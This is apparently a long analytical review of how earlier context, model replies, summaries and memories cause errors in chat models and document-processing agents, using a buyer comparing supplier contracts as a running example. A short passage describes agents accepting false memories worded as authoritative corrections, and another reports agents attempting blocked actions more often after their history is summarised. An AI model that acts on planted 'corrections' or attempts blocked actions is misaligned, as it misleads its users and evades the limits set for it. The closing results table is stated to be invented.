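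Comparing the leading models has become harder because Anthropic and OpenAI now report different long-context tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists only ProgramBench under long context, which requires an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled version it can run but not read as source code. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic values the benchmark because it resembles practical work and can fill the whole million-token window. But the average score doesn't separate errors in using a long context from errors in programming. OpenAI's page for Astra, from the same month, lists only MRCR under long context.

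Anthropic's GraphWalks scores are also from June, so they may understate what Claude can do now. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a model two versions newer in November.

### Why a falling score doesn't reveal the cause

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 percent on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent on those of up to a million. Both sets had eight nearly identical needles per conversation, so the drop looks like an effect of length. In the formula from the update tests, the chance of a right answer depends on its lead in attention score over its rivals. With seven rivals, the drop in accuracy corresponds to the lead shrinking from 4.3 points to 3.0.

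Several things could have reduced its lead. The extra text might have weakened the link between each poem and its number, as filler did in some experiments on binding. But the extra text is also more of the same artificial conversation and can include poems about other animals and other texts about tapirs, so a longer conversation can contain more partial matches even with the same number of full ones. The model also has to keep count over a greater distance. The score should fall with either a capacity limit or interference.

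Versions with different numbers of needles can be compared at the same length, but guessing is easier with fewer needles. If a model identified the right poem 60 percent of the time and otherwise picked at random, it would score 80 percent with two needles and 65 percent with eight, despite being equally good at identifying the poem in both. LLM Stats lists MiniMax's M1 40K model at 76.1 percent with two needles and 128,000 tokens. At a million tokens it scored 58.6 percent, which was the highest of the five models listed but not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

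A better test would keep the eight tapir poems and, as in the controlled experiments, fill the remaining space with either neutral text, such as chapters from a novel, or other poems. Each version would be run at two lengths. A version with a single tapir poem in the novel would show whether length lowers accuracy when there is no other poem to confuse with the target.

One older benchmark, Latent List, already varies the filler. The model has to work out the result of a fixed number of list operations in a computer program. Hong and colleagues report that adding operations that cancel each other out lowered accuracy more than adding commands that only print text. The kind of added text therefore mattered, as we would expect from interference. But some of the harm may come from extra work, because the model has to check that the operations cancel out, whereas it can safely ignore a print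 command.

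## How earlier turns affect later answers

Most of the tests described so far leave out the model's own earlier replies, such as the answer "60 days" about the second contract. Experiments on conversations show that a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse. But many of the documented cases start with a wrong guess, whereas the buyer's assistant had answered both earlier questions correctly.

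### One task in several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) splits complete instructions into pieces. One example is a mathematics problem about how much profit Josh made on a house. In the split version, the user first says that Josh sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. Another language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

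The six kinds of task were writing code, writing database queries, calling other programs, solving mathematics problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39 percent lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. The paper also gives average scores of 90 percent with the whole instruction and 65 percent in the conversations, a drop of only 28 percent. Both figures could be right if the 39 percent is an average of separate drops for each model and task, because a low score can fall by a large percentage without lowering the overall average much.

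Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by only 15 percent, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. This happened even though the scoring favored the conversations, since a model could answer after each message and its best attempt counted.

Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the main cause. But the drop doesn't show interference either. In the split version, a model often responds before it has all the facts, and its early guesses stay in the context. It also has to work out how the user's messages fit together. The facts in those messages don't compete with each other, since the model needs both the purchase price and the cost of repairs. The model's own earlier attempts are the texts most likely to compete with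 the right answer.

The first version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) argues that real conversations probably cause larger losses than its simulated ones, because the simulated ones are so simple. Its experiments did not include open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

### Unclear requests

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute models' failures in long conversations to the way people reveal what they want. A model may take a short follow-up message as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. They divide success into two steps, understanding the request and carrying it out. If a model could carry out 90 percent of the requests it understood, but understood the request in only 70 percent of conversations, it would succeed about 63 percent of the time without having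 become worse at the task.

One proposed remedy uses a second model to read the conversation and rewrite it as one complete instruction. This reportedly recovers much of the lost performance. But the model doing the task then sees only the rewritten instruction, not its own earlier replies, so the improvement could come from removing those replies or from resolving the ambiguity.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the user has left out necessary information. Information is missing early in a conversation, but by the last turn of these tests the user has normally revealed all of it. To support their argument, they also report that models of all sizes lose about 60 percent of their score. Laban and colleagues found a loss of 39 percent, so the 60 percent figure looks more like the share of the score that the models kept.

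### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of earlier replies more directly. They recorded five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, doing the split tasks. They then replayed the same user messages but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged". Each model wrote a new final answer, which they scored from 0 to 1.

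To check whether any improvement came from the shorter context, the researchers also repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

| Replacement | Conversations | Average change in score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 2,973 | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| One word, length-controlled subset | 264 | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
| Same length as the original, same subset | 264 | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |

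In the subset, the short and long replacements helped almost equally, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than their length. Length could still have a small effect, because the uncertainty range for the difference runs from about −0.04 to +0.04. The gain was larger in the subset than in the full set, but the ranges overlap, so this may be chance.

Splitting the instruction lowered the five models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, or 0.186 on average. The models' earlier replies might explain some of this loss, but removing them recovered only about a seventh of it. However, removing the replies also discards useful work, and the average combines large effects in both directions. DeepSeek V3.2 got worse by 0.149, so the other four models gained about 0.07 on average.

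The task mattered even more. Scores rose by 0.223 when the model had to call other programs and fell by 0.133 when it had to write code. A likely reason is that an early program call contains guessed settings that the model later repeats, while early code often contains parts the model still needs.

On the pass/fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Deleting all earlier replies would therefore be a poor general rule.

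### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues next looked for the earlier replies that caused the low scores. They chose 237 conversations in which a model did clearly worse than it did with the complete instruction. In each, they replaced one earlier reply, let the model rewrite everything after it, and repeated this for every other earlier reply. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5 percent of the replacements raised the score, 57.6 percent left it unchanged and 10.8 percent lowered it.

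These figures overstate how well the replacements would do in ordinary conversations. In four of the six tasks, every selected conversation had failed completely, so its score could only stay the same or rise. Replacements could lower the score only in the other two tasks, describing tables and summarizing documents, and about a third of the replacements there did.

Luck may also account for some of the successes. Li and colleagues compared each new result with the original run, rather than with a fresh run that left every reply in place. They tried about six replacements per conversation. If a rerun had a 15 percent chance of succeeding by luck, six attempts would produce at least one success 62 percent of the time. The share due to luck may be much lower, because they used settings that make models answer as consistently as possible. But when they repeated 60 of the replacements with the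 largest effects, 17 did not give the same kind of result in all three runs.

Replacing a reply was about as likely to help whether the reply was near the final request or far from it. This differs from some of the update tests, in which models mostly returned the values just before the last. In Qwen3-14B, the only model examined internally, the amount of attention on a reply didn't predict whether replacing it would help. A reply can also affect the answer indirectly, through later replies that build on it, so the share of attention it gets at the end may be a poor measure of its influence.

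The user's messages also stayed fixed. If a model had said only "Acknowledged", a real user would probably have objected or explained the request again. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results don't show how many mistakes a user would have seen before that.

### Leaving replies out of real conversations

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. The models wrote new answers to the users' messages, with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. In the main test, the earlier replies came from the original conversations, so other models had written most of them.

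Leaving out all earlier replies but keeping the user's messages made answers somewhat worse for most models. When the history instead contained replies each model had written itself, two of the smaller models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, did better with those replies removed, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 did worse. Deleting the user's messages as well made answers worse for every model.

Whether the earlier replies helped depended on the request. GPT-5 classed 36.4 percent of the later messages as new requests that make sense without the conversation, and on these, answers with and without the earlier replies were about equally good. On follow-up requests, answers with the full history were more often better, but GPT-5.2's answer without the earlier replies was still better in roughly 30 percent of comparisons, and Qwen3-4B's in roughly 40 percent.

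Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it in full. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that divides the text in a table into segments, and later for one that works on a single piece of text. The model wrote the right function when it had summaries, but with the full history it reused the first program and never wrote the new function. The first program was an acceptable answer to the first request, so this looks like interference between two similar tasks.

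In another example, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators. The user then pasted an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract. The model's abstract included both, repeating the mistake from its earlier reply.

A third example is less convincing. A user asked GPT-5.2 about a government program that paid people to trade in old cars, and later asked for a summary of a particular paper about it. The model credited the paper to the wrong authors. Huang and colleagues think the model had drawn on a different paper by those authors in its first answer. But the part of that answer they quote doesn't name those authors, so the mistake could have come from the model's training instead.

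To estimate how common such errors are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2. Haiku flagged 14.3 percent of the replies as containing harmful material from an earlier reply, and 39.3 percent of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. The most common error was following an earlier assumption or task instead of the latest instruction.

Huang and colleagues then took the 96 flagged replies in the three largest groups, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude flagged none of the new answers. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, rather than the length of the context. That is probably right, but the test could hardly have come out differently, because Claude was looking for errors carried over from earlier replies and those replies were gone. The test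 also doesn't show that the new answers were correct.

### Earlier questions in a search

A user's earlier messages can help even when the model's earlier replies don't. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions into conversational clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. At each turn, the system searched a collection of documents using either all the user's messages so far or only the latest one.

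Spreading a question over a conversation, instead of asking it all at once, lowered the average score by 5.1 points out of 100 when the search used all the messages and by 7.1 points when it used only the latest. Six of the seven methods did better with the earlier messages, which often contain the name that a later clue calls "that person" or "that film". The exception was BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, perhaps because each old message adds words that match the wrong documents.

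Handa and Azad also put all the clues into a single message, which separates the effect of rewording the question from the effect of spreading it over several turns. The table shows points lost, so a negative number is a gain.

| Search method | Lost by rewording | Lost by spreading over turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
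| HippoRAG (follows links between names) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Average of all seven | 5.8 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

On average, rewording the question accounted for the entire loss, and spreading the question over several turns helped slightly. One reason is that the system could search several times. The model was also scored on its best attempt, as in the tests by Laban and colleagues.

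Even when searches based on the complete question and on the conversation both found all the necessary documents, models scored 11.6 points lower with the conversation. Handa and Azad conclude that models have trouble combining evidence from different turns. But their setup gives the model the whole conversation and only the documents from the latest search. If their comparison counts documents found at any turn, some of the evidence may have been missing from the context when the model gave its last answer, which would not be interference.

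In these tests, the earlier messages always concern the same question as the later ones. But in the buyer's chat, the earlier messages name other suppliers, so adding them to a search about the third contract could bring back clauses from the first two.

### Edits that undo earlier work

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, studied ten-turn conversations in which a user asks for a website and then requests changes. They measured forgetting as the share of features that worked when the model first built them but no longer worked at the end. With written instructions, the share was 21.4 percent for GPT-4o, 22.8 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and 4.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

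Losses typically occurred when several requests affected the same part of the site. In one example, the model built a banner at turn 5, but when it rewrote the file that controls the site's appearance at turn 8, an older version of the page header replaced the banner. This looks like proactive interference. Other losses may be omissions, since a model that rewrites a long file can leave something out even if nothing else in the conversation resembles it.

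Spreading the requests over a conversation didn't always lower the final score. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 77.5 percent of the tests when it received all the requests at once and 45.5 percent when it received them over a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 57.2 to 75.0 percent, perhaps because building the site in small steps was easier.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of length in 12 of the conversations with Claude by reducing the maximum length of each reply from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens, which also shortened the later context. Claude's score rose from 42.0 to 47.8 percent. It scored 76.1 percent on the same sites when it received all the requests at once, so the shorter context recovered only about a sixth of the loss. But the lower limit also cut off 88 percent of the replies, so a shorter context with complete code might have helped more.

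Repeating all the earlier instructions at each turn reduced GPT-4o's forgetting from 21.4 to 6.3 percent. The repetition added text, so it should have increased forgetting if length were the main cause. Another method, in which an agent tested the site against every earlier request and the model then rebuilt it, reduced forgetting to 0.4 percent.

### Patients' follow-up questions

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected medical conversations from an online forum where physicians answer patients. They gave five models the patients' questions one at a time and compared the models' answers with the physicians'. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

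This decline alone is weak evidence of interference, because the first and third questions differ in kind. The first usually describes a medical problem. A follow-up may challenge the physician's advice or consist only of "That makes sense". The physician may answer that remark with a safety warning, which the model must also give without being asked.

Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians' replies to check whether the models' own mistakes caused the decline. GPT-5 then scored 50.0 on the third question, lower than with its own replies. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 3.6 points, and the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant. Earlier mistakes therefore don't seem to explain most of the decline.

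But the physicians' replies were also much shorter, averaging 62 words compared with 386 for GPT-5. The models may have copied this brevity and left out details that the grader checked for, or they may have lacked useful information that their own longer replies would have contained.

In medical conversations, an answer was between 1.9 and 6.1 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong answer as after a correct one. Munnangi and Savage describe this as errors spreading from turn to turn. But some conversations are harder than others, which would produce the same pattern even if no answer affected the next.

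### Similar content or an earlier mistake

A model can repeat earlier material because that material resembles what the user now wants, or because the model made a mistake and keeps building on it. The table sorts some examples by whether the earlier material was wrong when it entered the conversation.

| Example | Was the earlier material wrong? | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses Josh's profit early and keeps the guess | Yes | Commitment to a mistake |
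| Two novels from an earlier reply appear in the abstract of a new essay | Yes | Both |
| The model reuses a program written for a different request | No | Interference |
| An old page header returns | No, but it is outdated | Interference |
| The assistant answers "60 days" for the third contract | No | Interference, if both contracts are in the context |

The two causes overlap, because a wrong answer that stays in the context is also a rival value, but they need different fixes. A user can correct an early guess about Josh's profit. In the buyer's case, 60 days is the right answer for the second contract, so the buyer would have to remove the earlier exchange or make it clearer which contract each answer belongs to.

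Neither of the main replacement experiments separates the effect of a reply's mistakes from the effect of its resemblance to the right answer, because replacing the reply with "Acknowledged" or unrelated text removes both. A better test would replace a wrong reply with a correct one on the same subject and of about the same length. If the later answer improved, the mistake was probably the cause, but if it didn't, similarity would remain a possible cause. The physicians' replies come closest to this, but their length differed too much.

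### An earlier file or an unrelated task

The buyer finished with one file and then asked the same question about another. None of these experiments quite reproduces that. The closest is the summary task used by Laban and colleagues, in which the user provides documents in batches and the model has to summarize them all and cite its sources. When Li and colleagues ran the six tasks on newer models, splitting the task lowered performance least overall on this one.

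That is mildly reassuring, because getting documents in batches generally didn't confuse the models much. But all the documents went into a single summary, so the models never had to set the earlier ones aside. Li and colleagues also note that the size of a drop can depend on the starting score, since a low score has less room to fall.

The best evidence here on changing tasks comes from the new requests in Huang and colleagues' conversations. Earlier replies made little difference to the answers to these requests on average, so switching to an unrelated task in the same chat is probably not very harmful. But the user's earlier messages stayed in the context in both versions, so the comparison shows only the effect of the replies. An average can also hide cases such as the reused program, in which the new request resembled an old one.

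A direct test could put one of three exchanges before the third contract: the second contract with its question and answer, the same exchange with the answer replaced by "Acknowledged", or an unrelated article of the same length with its own question and answer. Comparing the original exchange with the unrelated article would measure the interference, and comparing it with the "Acknowledged" version would show how much of the interference comes from the assistant's reply.

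The experimenter could also put a false figure in that reply, such as 45 days when the second contract requires 60. If the assistant then gave 45 days for the third contract, the error would have come from the earlier reply. If it gave 60, the error would more likely have come from the second contract.

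## Agents that work through many documents

Suppose the buyer asks an agent to read forty supplier contracts, list their notice periods in a spreadsheet, and draft letters ending five of the contracts. The agent may work for hours, opening drafts, signed versions and amendments, running searches and writing notes. Everything it reads or writes enters its context. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool results, such as the contents of opened files, made up about 84 percent of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn.

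If a chat assistant wrongly answers "60 days", the buyer has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent may put the figure directly into a letter, or enter it in the spreadsheet and later read it back as if it came from the contract.

Agents also lose text from their context more often than chat assistants do. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now routinely replace older material with a summary well before the context window is full. So an agent may confuse two contracts because both are in its context, or because a summary omitted the line that distinguished them.

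### Asking for an earlier version

*MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from histories in which facts keep changing. It uses short artificial stories about people who move between rooms (from an older test called bAbI), long conversations with users whose preferences change, and successive versions of Wikipedia articles and code projects. The average history has 86 updates and about 139,000 tokens. Some of the 15,600 questions ask for the latest value and others for an earlier one, such as the value two edits ago. The rest require counting, ordering or combining several facts.

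They tested seven systems. One gives the model the whole history, two search it for the most relevant pieces, and four have a model write and revise a memory as it reads. The average accuracy was 27.9 percent, and the best system, MemAgent, reached 33.4 percent. The table shows the accuracy of three of the systems, all using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write the answers.

| History | Value asked for | Whole history | Search (HippoRAG) | Memory (MemAgent) |
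|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial stories | Latest | 57.4 | 70.0 | 85.7 |
| Artificial stories | Earlier | 16.1 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Wikipedia versions | Latest | 23.3 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| Wikipedia versions | Earlier | 14.5 | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| Code versions | Latest | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| Code versions | Earlier | 27.1 | 30.6 | 24.0 |

Much of this failure probably comes from missing text. Qwen could take in 65,000 tokens, while the average Wikipedia history had 195,000. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which has a million-token window, answered more than 80 percent of the questions about a single value when given the whole history, well above the search and memory systems. When Lee and colleagues examined four of those systems on Wikipedia questions, the evidence was in the search results or memory only 58.3 percent of the time. Wrong answers despite available evidence lowered accuracy by another 25.2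 percentage points.

The artificial stories are better evidence about the cause, because even the longest has only about 900 tokens. When Qwen had the whole story in its context, its accuracy fell from 98 percent after at most 10 facts to 44 percent after more than 80. A capacity limit is unlikely to explain this drop in so short a text. But the questions also got harder. Asking where Daniel was "for the sixteenth most recent time" makes sense only after he has been in sixteen places, and the model then has to count back through them.

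Accuracy also dropped on questions asked right after a fact changed, from 95.7 to 87.0 percent with the whole story and from 62.0 to 30.3 percent with search. One new sentence barely changes the length, so the old value is a more likely cause than length.

### What adding dates changed

The systems were generally less accurate on questions about facts from further back. To test whether similar facts caused this, Lee and colleagues added dates and times to the facts and questions in the artificial stories. Accuracy then fell much less with distance, whether the systems had the whole story in context or used search.

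This points to interference rather than a capacity limit. The dates made the text longer without removing any old values, which shouldn't help if capacity is the problem. They should reduce interference, because each date gives its fact a cue that the others don't share. However, a dated question also means the model doesn't have to count back sixteen moves, so some of the improvement may come from an easier task.

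Another of their experiments gives weaker evidence of interference. They inserted sentences between the facts, either taken from novels or written in the same style as the facts. Accuracy generally fell as they added more, but with the whole story in the context, the two kinds of sentence lowered it about equally. But the researchers had removed any similar sentences that could change the answer, so the remaining ones didn't fully compete with the facts. Qwen may therefore have had trouble with both added text and old values.

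The dates were tested only on artificial stories, where a program writes every sentence and can easily add a date. Dates are harder to use in real documents. A new version of a contract repeats most of the old text, so the same notice period may appear under five dates, and the contract may take effect on a different date from its signing. Questions about the Wikipedia versions were hard even though those versions already had timestamps. But the questions often identified a version by the number of edits, as in "42 edits before the latest version", so the timestamps didn't directly give the answer.

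### Replacing outdated facts

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, ICLR 2026) tested whether agents can let a newer fact replace an older one. In one part of its benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, a long text contains pairs of contradictory facts, with the newer one always later. The facts have serial numbers, and the agent is instructed to treat a larger number as newer and to rely on the newest fact.

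The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The full text had about 262,000 tokens, and the search and memory systems used GPT-4o mini to write their answers.

| System | Questions about one fact | Questions that combine facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search (HippoRAG-v2) | 54 | 5 |
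| GPT-4o mini with memory (MemGPT) | 28 | 3 |

Missing text also matters here, because the two GPT-4o models could take in only 128,000 tokens and the test dropped the oldest text when they reached that limit.

The task is solvable when the text is short. At 6,000 tokens, the reasoning model o4-mini got 100 percent on single facts and 80 percent on combinations. At 32,000 tokens, it got 61 and 14 percent. The cause of this decline is unclear from these scores, because a longer text also contains more pairs in the same format. But each pair still has only one outdated fact, so the number of facts competing directly with a given answer doesn't necessarily grow.

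The older fact in each pair is true in the real world, and the newer one is made up. When a model gives the older fact, the answer may come from the context or from its training data. A private contract avoids this ambiguity because its terms wouldn't be in the training data.

The serial numbers didn't prevent these errors, although dates helped a lot in the artificial stories. One likely reason is that the dated questions named the date, while in this test the model had to find both facts and compare their serial numbers. If so, the buyer would probably get a better answer by asking for "the notice period in the version signed on March 3" than by leaving the agent to work out which version is current. Newer models would probably do better on this test, given GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores.

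### Competition in an agent's memory

*Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the question and the right answer the same while changing the other memories. The researchers used 50 travel-planning scenarios in which an agent has to follow an updated preference. They added up to eight memories of different kinds, and a search then passed the three best-matching memories to the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With no added memories, the model followed the update 84 percent of the time. The table shows how often it did so with eight added memories.

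| Added memories | Search by matching words | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84 | 80 |
| Unrelated | 82 | 66 |
| Repeated history | 50 | 38 |
| Conflicting value for the same preference | 34 | 40 |

The number of memories was the same in every row, so their content must explain most of the difference. But much of the competition between memories happened during the search. With word matching and conflicting values, the right memory reached the model only 34 percent of the time. The model always answered correctly when it did, so a better model wouldn't have helped. With search by meaning, the right memory reached the model 54 percent of the time, and the model used it correctly in 74 percent of those cases, so both the search and the model caused errors.

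The wording of a false memory mattered more than how recent it was. In a separate test with word matching, agents accepted a false memory 2 percent of the time when it was only a recent mention, but 26 percent of the time when it was worded as an authoritative correction. An email with "CORRECTION" in its subject line might mislead the buyer's agent in the same way, even if the contract never changed.

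### Damage that stays in the file

An agent can also damage a document without confusing it with another. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tests this with pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then merges the files back into one in date order. The researchers ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 professional fields and scored how much of the original content survived.

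The 19 models preserved about 50 percent of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 71.5 percent. These models were current in April 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them. About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip. The damage was mostly missing content in the weaker models and mostly incorrect content in the best ones.

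Each edit took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier replies and damage could build up only through the file. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3 percent after the first round trip. If it had lost the same fraction of what remained in every later round trip, it would have ended with about 56 percent, less than it actually preserved. Ordinary accumulation is therefore enough to explain the decline without growing interference.

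After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91.4 percent of the content in 1,000-token documents but only 59.9 percent in 10,000-token documents. A constant error rate per line would have produced about the same percentage for both sizes, so each line was harder to preserve in the larger documents. The cause could be length itself, but a long ledger also has more entries that resemble one another.

By default, the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of documents on related topics that it didn't need. Without them, GPT-5.4's score was 0.4 points higher after two edits and 6.3 points higher after 20. The researchers had checked that these documents didn't interfere with the edits, but they didn't compare them with unrelated files of the same length, so we can't tell whether the difference came from the documents' similarity or their length.

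Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on average when given tools to read files, write files and run code. They opened only 7 to 22 percent of the extra files, so confusion with those files probably didn't cause the drop. But they processed two to five times as many input tokens, and they often rewrote files by hand instead of using code to make precise changes. The tools were basic, so a better-designed agent might do better.

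### Ways to manage an agent's context

Most remedies remove text and competing facts together, so their success wouldn't show which of the two had caused the errors.

| Remedy | What success would support | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old tool results | Capacity limit or interference | A detail that turns out to matter later |
| Summarize | Capacity limit or interference | Exact wording, and which file each fact came from |
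| Keep searchable notes | Capacity limit or interference | Anything the notes omit and the search misses |
| Use a separate helper for each document | Capacity limit or interference | Links between documents |
| Label versions | Interference, because the text gets longer | Little, unless the labels are wrong |
| Resolve contradictions in advance | Interference, if the length stays the same | The history, and any sign that there was a conflict |

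Lindenbauer and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 tasks, replacing tool results older than ten turns with a short placeholder. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 53.4 percent of the tasks with its full history and 54.8 percent with old results deleted, while the cost per task fell from $1.29 to $0.61. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, however, deleting old results lowered the share of tasks solved from 40.4 to 36.4 percent. The gains and losses were small in all five setups, so old results seem to have done these agents little net harm. Deleting by age is riskier for the buyer, whose agent may need the first contract at the end.

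A model can also choose which parts of its context to hide. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models tools for this in *Sculptor* and tried them on Wang and Sun's update test. With 128 updates per category, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 65 to 87 percent, but with four updates it dropped from 99 to 90. DeepSeek-V3 didn't improve on average. The models also needed instructions written for this test, because without them Claude mostly used the search tool. Still, hiding old text seems more promising than telling a model to ignore it, which had limited success in Wang and Sun's experiments. Removing the agent's own earlier replies has had mixed results.

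A summary can erase the difference between two documents. *KVMem* (2026) points out that different histories can produce the same summary, and then no later step can tell them apart. If an agent writes "three contracts reviewed, notice periods between 30 and 90 days" in its summary, it has to reopen the files to find out which period belongs to which supplier. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the context grows, which also makes it hard to predict what they will leave out.

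*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared summaries with full histories on 168 tasks that involve operating simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1 percent with the full history, 76.8 percent with summaries and 53.2 percent when the system dropped the oldest messages. The full histories peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, so a summary had little excess text to remove.

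Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs from a separate set of tasks to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent had followed a specific entry in the summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and a tool result contradicted three more. In one case, a friend had asked for certain movie titles, but the instruction in the summary was to send "the comma-separated movie list", so the agent sent every title it had. These errors came from the summary, not from competing documents. When Min and Chen removed entries that had no source, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percent, depending on the model and benchmark.

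Summaries can also weaken the effect of recent events. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents attempted blocked actions and repeated earlier actions more often after a summary replaced part of their history. Dropping the oldest messages worked at least as well as summarizing, except at the tightest context limit, where the agents solved 72.8 percent of tasks with summaries and 42.2 percent without. But these agents could look up lost information in the apps again, which isn't possible when the only copy of an email is in the conversation.

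**Searchable notes.** In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up, rather than repeatedly compressing the conversation into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much this helps. Anthropic reports that file-based notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This suggests newer models make better use of notes, but the game doesn't test whether a model can keep the details of different contracts separate.

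Notes can preserve exact wording and filenames that a summary would drop, but they can also preserve mistakes. Searching old context for "notice period" would return clauses from all forty contracts, so the clauses would compete in the search instead, as happened in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

A separate helper agent could read each contract in its own context and return the notice clause with the filename. A coordinating agent would then receive forty short answers. Helpers could not copy from another contract while reading, because each would see only its own. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this arrangement, and Lee and colleagues mention specialized agents only as a direction for future work. If it worked, an experimenter could investigate why by adding neutral filler to each helper's contract until its context was as long as the original context. If accuracy stayed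 high, the absence of similar documents would be the likely reason.

The helper for the third contract would miss an amendment filed under another name. The coordinator would still have forty competing notice periods in its context, though each would come with its supplier's name.

Labeling files takes little effort, and the evidence so far suggests using the same label in the file and the question. The label must also identify the right file. A label such as "newest" might not, because the newest file may be an unsigned draft.

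A person or a program could instead decide which value is current before the agent starts. In Guo and colleagues' warehouse test, this removed all the errors, but it also shortened the text and meant the models no longer had to calculate the answer. For contracts, deciding whether an amendment is in force may take legal judgment. If the program gets it wrong, the agent will receive only the wrong value, with no sign that the documents disagreed.

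### A real quotation from the wrong file

Suppose the agent writes "60 days, clause 14.2" in the row for the third contract, but the clause 14.2 that says 60 days is in the second contract. A reviewer who searches the folder for "60 days" will find it and may accept the entry. The same search would probably expose an invented figure, so a figure copied from the wrong contract can be harder to catch.

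The check that Min and Chen propose could miss it too. Their system tests whether a summary entry contains information from a tool result or from the previous summary. The figure 60 came from a tool result, so the entry might pass. If it did, the figure would also pass the next check, because it would already be in the previous summary.

A better check must identify the document and version that each statement came from. The agent could record the filename, the version and an exact quotation for every figure. A program could then open only that file, look for the quotation and confirm that the file names the right supplier. Someone would still have to decide which version is in force. For a claim such as "60 days by registered mail", the period and the method each need a quotation. Otherwise, a claim that combines terms from two contracts could pass the check.

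If another model does the checking, it should receive the named file in a new context, without the agent's notes. Otherwise, the same competing clauses could mislead it too.

### A test that an operator can run

A company that runs such an agent can measure interference on its own documents by keeping the final contract and the question the same and changing only what comes before them. The results here are invented.

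| Before the final contract | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 |
| Neutral files | 96 |
| Similar contracts, with the same total length as the neutral files | 84 |

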